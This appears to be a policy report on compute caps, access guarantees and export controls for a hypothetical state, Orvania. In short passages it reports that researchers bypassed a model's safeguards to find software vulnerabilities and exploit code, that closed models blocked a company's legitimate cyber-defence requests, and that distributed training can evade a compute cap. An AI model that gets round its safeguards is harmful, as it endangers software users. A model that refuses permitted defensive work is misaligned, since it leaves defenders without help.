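People disagree about how much distillation has helped developers catch up. Leicht cites reports that companies such as DeepSeek owe part of their success to it. In July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations against Chinese companies less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese developers deny the claim.

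Part of the objection to distillation is commercial. Leicht points out that a developer can't recover its research costs if a competitor copies the model within six months. If Orvania is offered access with a ban on distillation, it should ask whether the ban is meant to protect safety or revenue. A ban on using the model's answers to train large general models would address most of the safety concern, while a ban on all training would also stop Orvania from making a small model for its schools.

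### How quickly a share of chips could break the cap

Breakout time, a term from nuclear policy, is how long a state would need to finish a forbidden training run after deciding to break the agreement:

> breakout time = forbidden training compute ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation)

This is the earlier training formula turned around. At 40% utilisation, Orvania's 29 days for 10²⁴ operations become about 80 years for 10²⁷. States could also pool their shares:

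| Training run (FLOP) | Orvania alone (1,000 H100s) | 10 such states (10,000) | 100 such states (100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Orvania could not realistically break a cap of 10²⁷ alone, but a hundred states with the same allotment could do it together in less than a year.

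Even 100,000 H100s would be a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, not only their share of the total. If 100,000 chips are enough for a dangerous run, the risk remains even when inspectors are watching millions of others.

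The table assumes that pooled chips work together as well as chips in one building. In practice, the states would have to move them to one site, which other governments might notice, or train across many sites over slower connections. Barnett considers this second method, distributed training, one of the main ways around a compute cap. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might be able to hide it.

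Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on how fast other states can detect the run and stop it. Four weeks may be enough if inspectors are in the building, but ten months may be too short if nobody knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement leaves breakout times short because it lets states keep their chips. If states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to stop violators.

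A model that exceeds the cap isn't necessarily dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 is above a cap of 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download it. Orvania would have to go well beyond that cap to build something more dangerous than what is already available. Models below the cap can also be dangerous. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general models, but they warn that specialised biological models may need far less compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train. Orvania's chips could perform that many in about four minutes, so neither guarantee would make much difference to this risk.

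Under a low cap, the other parties have more reason to worry about chips, because even a small share could break the limit quickly. Under a high cap, they have more reason to worry about access, because the licensed models would be much more capable and a stolen copy would do more damage. Chips are also worth most to Orvania under a low cap, and access under a high one, so it should expect the most resistance to whichever guarantee would benefit it most.

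### Why a safe share may not stay safe

Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute falls like this to cheaper chips and better algorithms, and they distinguish two effects. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given investment buys better performance over time, so the biggest investors' models improve too.

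They illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual. As training becomes more efficient, the large developer is the first to reach a new capability, which might be dangerous. The medium-sized developer reaches it later, and the individual eventually does too, but by then the large developer has a much better model. The large developer may be able to use that lead for defence, for instance by finding weaknesses in software before others can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very good model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

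Leading developers have usually increased their lead by spending more on compute, which they could no longer do once they reached a compute cap. Smaller developers would still benefit from the access effect, so the leaders would probably lose some of the advantage that makes defence possible.

How soon this would matter depends on how fast algorithms and training data improve, and the estimates vary enormously:

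- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, but its other calculations range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50.
- Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
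- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly later models reach a level that others have already achieved. Its calculations give 16 or 60, depending on how they combine the data, and its overall expectation is about 20.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model that achieves a given score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the factor is about 3.

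The estimates differ so much partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare over a long period. Epoch AI says that fitting a line to so few points has sometimes produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year.

The first example of Orvania's training run used about a 160th of Grok 4's compute. If efficiency improves at a constant rate, the time until the same allotment can match Grok 4 is:

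> years = log(160) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement | Source of the figure | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.7 years |

Orvania would be matching a model from July 2025, so it might still be far behind the frontier. That is reassuring if the danger comes only from having the best model in the world, but much less so if a fixed level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe.

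Breakout times shrink at the same rate. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, or 80 years on Orvania's chips. After four years of 3-fold annual improvements, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a year. With 6-fold annual improvements, they could do it in 22 days. An allotment that looked harmless at signing could become dangerous before the chips were due for replacement.

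Smaller developers may not get the full benefit of these improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most improvements work this way, the largest developers gain the most. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny fraction of what Orvania's chips could do, so they are weak evidence that its share would stay safe.

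### Why some drafts also restrict research

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, inspectors must watch clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. At that rate, the MIRI draft's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

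Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow applications. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factof about 7, or roughly two years of normal progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would hardly restrain it. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

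The cap might slow research by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most of the measured gains came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, which a cap would prevent. Epoch AI takes this seriously but also gives a large role to better training data, and notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If better data matters that much, a cap alone would not stop the access effect, and a restriction that covered only algorithms would miss much of the progress.

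Restrictions on research would make Orvania's chips less threatening for longer, which should make a compute guarantee easier to obtain. But its universities could lose the right to work on better general training methods, and many of their researchers may want the chips for that work.

### Does the number of developers matter?

Suppose each developer has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, through an accident or through the theft of its model. If there are *n* developers and their failures are independent, then:

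> chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9% with five developers and 39% with fifty. This is the simplest argument for guaranteeing access to models rather than compute to train them, since access lets many states use AI without adding developers.

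However, the failures are unlikely to be independent. Developers copy each other's methods, use the same software and often adapt the same open-weight models, so one hidden flaw could affect many of them. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none do, the chance of a failure stays at 1% no matter how many developers there are. To the extent that failures are linked, the formula exaggerates the danger of adding developers.

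Competition has the opposite effect. If competition among fifty developers led each to cut corners and raised *p* to 2%, the total probability would be 64%. Having more developers would also make it harder for them all to stop in an emergency. Pilz and colleagues say that a joint pause would probably work only while few developers had the dangerous capability.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a careless sixth with a 10% chance raises the total chance from 4.9% to 14%. But fifty national developers with weak models might each have only a 0.01% chance, which together would raise the total from 4.9% to 5.4%.

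The risk depends mostly on how many developers can build something dangerous and how careful they are. Orvania can make its request easier to accept by agreeing to outside audits and the same security standards as licensed developers. It could also accept cloud hours instead of chips on its own soil. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify the work their customers run to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

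### The danger of relying on a few developers

Limiting the number of developers creates a different danger. If Orvania and a hundred other states run their public services on one company's model, a hidden flaw or sabotage could affect them all at once. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If a state has three independent suppliers, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is about 1 in 8,000. Having more developers therefore makes it less likely that a state is left without a working supplier, but more likely that at least one developer does serious harm.

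Having few developers also concentrates power. Pilz and colleagues warn that early leaders may entrench themselves by tying customers to their other products, even after losing their technical lead. Dennis and colleagues add that safety restrictions can concentrate power even if no one intends it. They compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accepted limits for security but have increasingly resented the lasting inequality.

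Scher and colleagues respond that the world is already heading for something worse. Without an agreement, they say, one to ten people might control a superintelligent AI. Their treaty would stop anyone from building one. This is a reasonable defence of a ban that applies to everyone, but not of an agreement with licensed developers, because those developers would keep a legal advantage over everybody else.

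A state might also need a model that nobody can stop it from using. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, came under cyberattack, it tried to use closed frontier models to respond. @IT reports that the models' safeguards blocked its requests, and that the company defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Safeguards that stop attackers can also stop defenders, particularly when a developer doesn't know who is asking.

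If a single mistake with a model could cause worldwide harm, having few developers is probably safer, as long as someone outside them can inspect and overrule them. For weaker models, the case for many suppliers is better.

### Open-weight models

The choice of guarantee may matter less if capable models are free to download. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Orvania or a criminal could already use these open-weight models without either guarantee.

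Other estimates run from about three months to ten:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December, measured by when closed models had first reached the same score.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete.
- For cyber capabilities, which matter more for proliferation, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported 6 to 7 months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government estimate of 4 to 7.
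- *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation. If that is right, chips and access to closed models help other developers keep up, and a guarantee of either would give them more than the models they can already download.

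A delay of a few months can also be valuable. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a critical period, in which governments can prepare defences. Open release ends that period immediately, because users can remove the safeguards.

A cap would therefore need rules on releasing weights as well as on training. If licensed developers could publish their best models, the lower limit for everyone else would do little to prevent proliferation. If licensed developers couldn't publish them, and unlicensed developers had to use a hundredth of the compute, open-weight models might fall about four years behind the frontier if training efficiency improved 3-fold a year, or two years behind if it improved 10-fold. Distillation could shorten this lag. The guarantees would then matter far more than they do today, because states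 could no longer download a model almost as good as the frontier.

Models already downloaded are a harder problem. Barnett points out that a state could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it. A ban on possession would probably take these models away from Orvania's hospitals more reliably than from criminals. Limits on further training would also do little, because small changes to a model need so little compute. SEA-LION's fine-tuning runs, for instance, were too small to need approval under the MIRI draft.

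Governments may also be unwilling to restrict open models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and @IT reports that 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions. Before Orvania gives up anything for a guarantee, it should find out whether the agreement would let licensed developers publish their weights. If it would, Orvania might get most of what it needs without giving anything up, but everyone the other parties are worried about would have the same access.

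## Finding out who can withdraw model access

If the agreement stops licensed developers from publishing weights, Orvania will have to use their models through an API, on servers it does not control. Its negotiators should find out who could cut off the service, because the developer is only one of several who can. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreigners, and by that night nobody in the world could use them.

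### Who can stop the service

When an Orvanian tax official asks a licensed model a question, the request travels over a network to a data centre, where a cloud company's chips run the developer's model. A bank or card company handles the payment. Each of these companies has to obey at least one government.

| Who | How they could stop the service | What Orvania should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Close an account, retire a model or leave a country | Who decides, and with how much notice |
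| Cloud host | Stop running the model or cut off a customer | Whether the model runs on more than one cloud |
| Home government | Require an export licence, impose sanctions or ask for a delay | Which countries' laws bind each company |
| Payment provider | Refuse or freeze a transfer | Whether a bank in another country could pay |
| Network provider | Block traffic or lose a cable | Whether there is a second route |

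The home government matters most because it can make the others withdraw access. Sanctions, for example, can require every company under its jurisdiction to stop dealing with a named person.

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. By both accounts, one official lost his e-mail while the court remained a customer. A guarantee that named only the Orvanian state might not protect a sanctioned minister from losing access.

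According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend or end its cloud operations in Europe. That promise offers some protection against a general shutdown, but it might not cover the loss of one person's account. A lawsuit could also take longer than the disruption itself, since the June episode was over in less than three weeks.

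### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed certain questions, including some on cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department restricting access to two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, according to Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's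 report on a copy of the letter. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Talks began over the weekend, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at over 100, all of them companies or federal agencies in the United States.

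On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 came back too. Bove wrote on 1 July that both models were available again to their respective users, but Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that Australian agencies had not regained Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) largely settles the question. It says Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including those abroad, but gives no date. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but Anthropic left the passage about its foreign partners unchanged.

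The legal restriction ended on 30 June, while foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. A developer that wants good relations with its government may keep asking for permission it no longer legally needs. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

### The reasons and the legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

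Anthropic objected that this was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that older and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. It argued that governments would essentially stop new releases if they applied this standard to the whole industry, because probably no developer can make a model that nobody can trick. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

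Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to play down the danger. The government may have had evidence it did not share. But according to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Consulting officials beforehand had not protected the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that the authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable.

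Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in an article on Mondaq. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

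Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented in several respects:

- The department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas a rule of January 2025 had covered only weights.
- It counted the use of a model through an API as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought it had none.
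- It relied on a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The customer may have had a good case, but Anthropic had already switched the models off. An opinion that US law doesn't allow such a cutoff should therefore give Orvania's lawyers little comfort, because a supplier facing criminal penalties will probably comply before it contests the order.

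### Who was allowed to use Mythos

Foreign access to Mythos had been uneven since April, when Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company made this choice itself, two months before the export order.

Semafor reported in May that Anthropic had refused the European Union's request to give its regulators access. OpenAI then offered the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that diplomacy helped.

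On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, based in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large countries and international suppliers. Orvania has only 50 million people, so even its national power grid might have to wait.

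The new group was to include ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described as the first EU body to get access. Australian security agencies received the preview at about the same time. After the export order, Anthropic told ENISA on 19 June that it would not get access. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they still had the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

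Anthropic had not explained how it decided who could keep the preview. The Next Web concludes that the order's wording mattered more than the merits of each user. This fits the known cases, but there are only a few. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early July European NATO allies were demanding access to models that only a few countries, including Britain, had at first been allowed to evaluate.

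The US government can also restrict access without an order. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and said it did not want the arrangement to become permanent. A foreign customer denied access this way has no formal decision to appeal and may never learn who made the choice.

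OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, first to selected organisations, with broader paid plans and Amazon's cloud to follow, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *OpenAI's Astra Model Shifts Japan's AI Policy* (2026). The newsletter describes the launch as pushing Japan towards its own AI safeguards.

A guarantee of access to "every model a licensed developer offers to the public" would have covered Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, and would have covered GPT-5.6 only after the delay. If Orvania wants the strongest models to defend its networks, it has to ask for the restricted versions by description and expect to meet security conditions.

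### What a cutoff costs

The June cutoff did little lasting damage to most customers. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so probably few of them depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The episode is a poor guide to what would happen if a state lost a model that its hospitals had used for two years.

Security teams probably lost more. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) argued that the controls restricted only "organizations that desperately need to test their systems and code". Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so by its account these users had no equal substitute.

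Switching to another model can take minutes if a programmer only has to change a name in a settings file, but it takes longer in a large organisation. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that move to the newest model automatically. They also warned that a replacement might need a fresh check against data-handling rules and promises to customers. A health ministry would also have to test the replacement on medical questions.

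Suppose Orvania's public services send 100,000 requests a day to a model and lose it for 18 days. Without a replacement, 1.8 million requests go unanswered. If staff take four days to switch to a model that can handle 90% of the work, the number falls to 540,000. Testing the replacement in advance, which is inexpensive compared with the outage, would let them switch at once and reduce the number to 180,000.

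The second model should come from a different country, or run from weights that Orvania already holds. Using three American suppliers protects well against a technical fault at one of them, but the US government could cut off access to all three. China's government could also restrict its developers, so buying from both countries helps only if Orvania can manage with either country's models alone.

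### Safety measure or coercion

If a model turns out to be dangerous after release, somebody has to be able to stop people using it. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty would require every party to prepare for this. Anthropic, while objecting to the June order, said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In Nairametrics' *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access* (2026), Brad Carson, who heads the AI safety organisation Public First, called it appropriate to recall dangerous AI models but described the handling of Fable as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

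The case for giving defenders a head start is also a safety argument, and RUSI accepts that developers may need to vet experts and control where they work. But it objects that outsiders cannot see how officials choose. In an executive order of 2 June, the US government asked developers to give it a preview of certain models before any other partner, and the threshold for which models this covers is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which empowers regulators to examine models on published legal grounds.

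People who see withdrawal as coercion point out that a government which controls access for security reasons can also use that control to bargain for other things. Leicht expects this to happen eventually, because the Trump administration tends to combine unrelated issues in negotiations, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to win a trade dispute. In The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026), a State Department official offered a milder reading, saying that the United States could lead an alliance on AI and still protect critical technology.

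The June order looks more like a clumsy safety measure than an attempt to coerce other states. In the published parts of his letters, Lutnick makes demands of Anthropic but not of any foreign government. But nationality is a strange test of who might misuse a model, since an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell citizens from foreigners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation everyone would need in a crisis. Whatever Washington intended, other governments now know that it can cut off their access overnight.

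The motive for a withdrawal may make little difference to the affected state on the first day, but it affects how the dispute could end. A developer can fix a security flaw, as Anthropic did within weeks, but a new filter won't help if the real issue is a trade negotiation. Orvania should at least ask that any withdrawal on safety grounds come with written reasons and apply to domestic users too, unless the other side can explain why domestic users are safer. The contract would have to settle what Orvania could claim if the other side refused.

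### Does the threat work?

A threat to withdraw access is strongest when the customer cannot replace the service. It weakens with use, because customers who have lost a service once start looking for alternatives. In an action plan published on 7 July, the European Commission described Europe as a user of AI systems "that others can suddenly switch off" and called for European frontier models. In Britain, a group of companies announced plans for what they call the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. RUSI expects restrictions to make developing countries more willing to use Chinese open-weight models, in which case American companies would lose customers and Washington would lose influence.

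Plans like these may not produce a substitute soon. Sevenard and Cook (2026) argue in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that Europe lacks the cheap electricity, chips and capital to build its own frontier models quickly, and that rejecting American AI without those resources would leave it with an empty independence. A country of Orvania's size has even less chance of replacing the best models, though a national model could serve as a fallback.

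The power to withhold any particular model fades quickly, however. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the same class as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The lasting power is deciding who gets each new model first. Early access matters a great deal for cyber defence, where a few months' delay could leave a hospital exposed to attack, but very little for a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms.

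Developers lose money when they lose customers, so they have a reason to resist their government. Leicht thinks this protection is weaker than it looks. Answering queries takes compute, so when compute is scarce, a developer can sell the capacity one country no longer uses to customers elsewhere. In June the strongest commercial pressure probably came from the Americans who lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing its own voters, and the next restriction might last longer than 18 days.

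Leicht suggests that states gain leverage by offering American companies cheap power for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a company broke its promise, the state could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. If the US government ordered companies to withdraw access, they would have a reason to lobby against the order. This could work for a country with plenty of spare electricity. Orvania would need to host a data centre valuable enough for its owner to care about losing it, and losing 1,000 chips, worth about $31 million, would matter little to a company that owns a million.

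A compute cap could make a threat to withdraw access more powerful. If the agreement licensed only a few developers, stopped them from publishing weights and kept everyone else's training runs small, a state that lost access would have few alternatives. The governments behind the agreement would be asking Orvania to give up its alternatives and trust them not to exploit its dependence. Orvania therefore has good reason to insist on at least two licensees under different governments, and on the right to keep a capable fallback model on its own servers.

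## Finding out who can withdraw compute

A state with its own chips can still depend on foreign suppliers, although people who distrust access guarantees often argue that it is independent. The order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June could not have stopped a model already running on Orvania's own servers. But Orvania would have bought those servers abroad and would have to replace them within a few years. Before it pays extra for independence, it should find out who can interfere with the chips and how long they would stay useful if someone did.

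### From design to retirement

| Stage | Who can interfere | When Orvania would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip designer | At the next order |
| Manufacture | The factory and the firms that equip it | At the next order |
| Export | Any government whose technology is in the chip | Before delivery |
| Cloud operation, if Orvania rents | The operator and its government | Within minutes |
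| Software and drivers | The chip designer | Gradually, as unrepaired flaws build up |
| Spare parts | The server maker | As parts fail |
| Power | The grid operator, or a neighbour that sells electricity | At once |
| Replacement | Everyone in the first three rows | After about five years |

The United States can act at several of these stages even if it doesn't make the chip. Its export law covers advanced chips from foreign factories that use American technology or equipment, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this still applies to shipments anywhere in the world. Even if a Taiwanese factory were willing to sell to Orvania, the US government could still block the sale.

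Designing its own chip would not free Orvania from this. Since November 2026, factories have needed a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". *Controls In The Cloud* (law firm Holland & Knight, 2026) notes that designers based outside certain groups of countries can't become authorised, and that even Israeli designers are excluded.

Suppliers can also stop maintaining equipment they have already delivered. The best-known case involves chipmaking machines. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a Rhodium Group paper, describes how the United States made its toolmakers immediately withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines. Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades but let their companies keep servicing installed machines. The companies had argued that Chinese engineers would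 quickly take over the work, so leaving would only make China independent sooner.

Servers need much less specialist care than these machines. Orvania could train its own technicians and buy 50 spare H100s for about $1.6 million. It could also keep using old drivers if updates stopped, although newer models might not run on them.

### The rule that rationed chips by country

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. This is probably the closest a government has come to allocating compute by country. It divided the world into three groups:

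- Eighteen allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could import advanced chips without a numerical limit.
- China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo faced an effective ban.
- Everyone else, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, had a ceiling.

BIS set the ceiling in units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

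> TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If a country used all of them for one training run at 40% utilisation, it would need about nine and a half months to match the training compute of Grok 4.

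The AI law database AGORA has the full text in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS would normally approve licences up to the ceiling and refuse them above it. A country that gave the US government certain assurances could get up to twice as much, but Goujon and colleagues found no route by which it could join the first group. Approval only gave permission to buy, as with the presumption of approval in the MIRI draft.

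Orvania's 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP. The rule let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, so it would hardly have affected an allotment of that size. A regional facility with 10,000 chips would have needed licences and used up a fifth of its host country's allowance.

The rule allowed much larger clusters if the US government had vetted the owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips belonging to approved companies did not count against the host country's ceiling. A company from the first group could put up to 7% of its compute in any one country of the middle group, if it kept at least 75% within the first group. A company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Orvania, more than Orvania's own ceiling. Companies from the middle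 group could apply for a separate allowance, which rose to 320,000 H100s per country in 2027.

The framework would also have required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would normally have refused licences for recipients based outside the first group. Open weights were exempt, as were closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open model. If Orvania had negotiated for a licensed developer's closed weights, the developer might have been unable to deliver them legally.

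### Four months of predictability

The framework had critics almost everywhere. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it "sweeping" and "interventionist". Goujon and colleagues thought some of the quotas defied market logic and could soon be obsolete. They also noted that the framework split the European Union's single market, since only some member states were in the first group. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described a two-tier world order in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest, and predicted that the rule would backfire.

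In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the government to keep and strengthen the rule, chiefly to limit China's access to compute and stop chip smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also had a commercial interest in limiting their access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that a three-year roadmap would give the industry "predictability". Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the government was dropping it. BIS never enforced the rule, but did not formally remove it from the regulations until November 2026. A ministry that had planned its data centres around the three-year allocation would have had to start again after four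 months.

### What replaced the framework

The Trump administration first turned to promoting exports. An executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) created a programme to sell "full-stack" packages of American AI technology. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, describes the programme as a promotion-only alternative to the framework. It notes that a package encourages countries buying American hardware to commit to American models too. A state that accepted a package could end up with a single government able to restrict its access to both.

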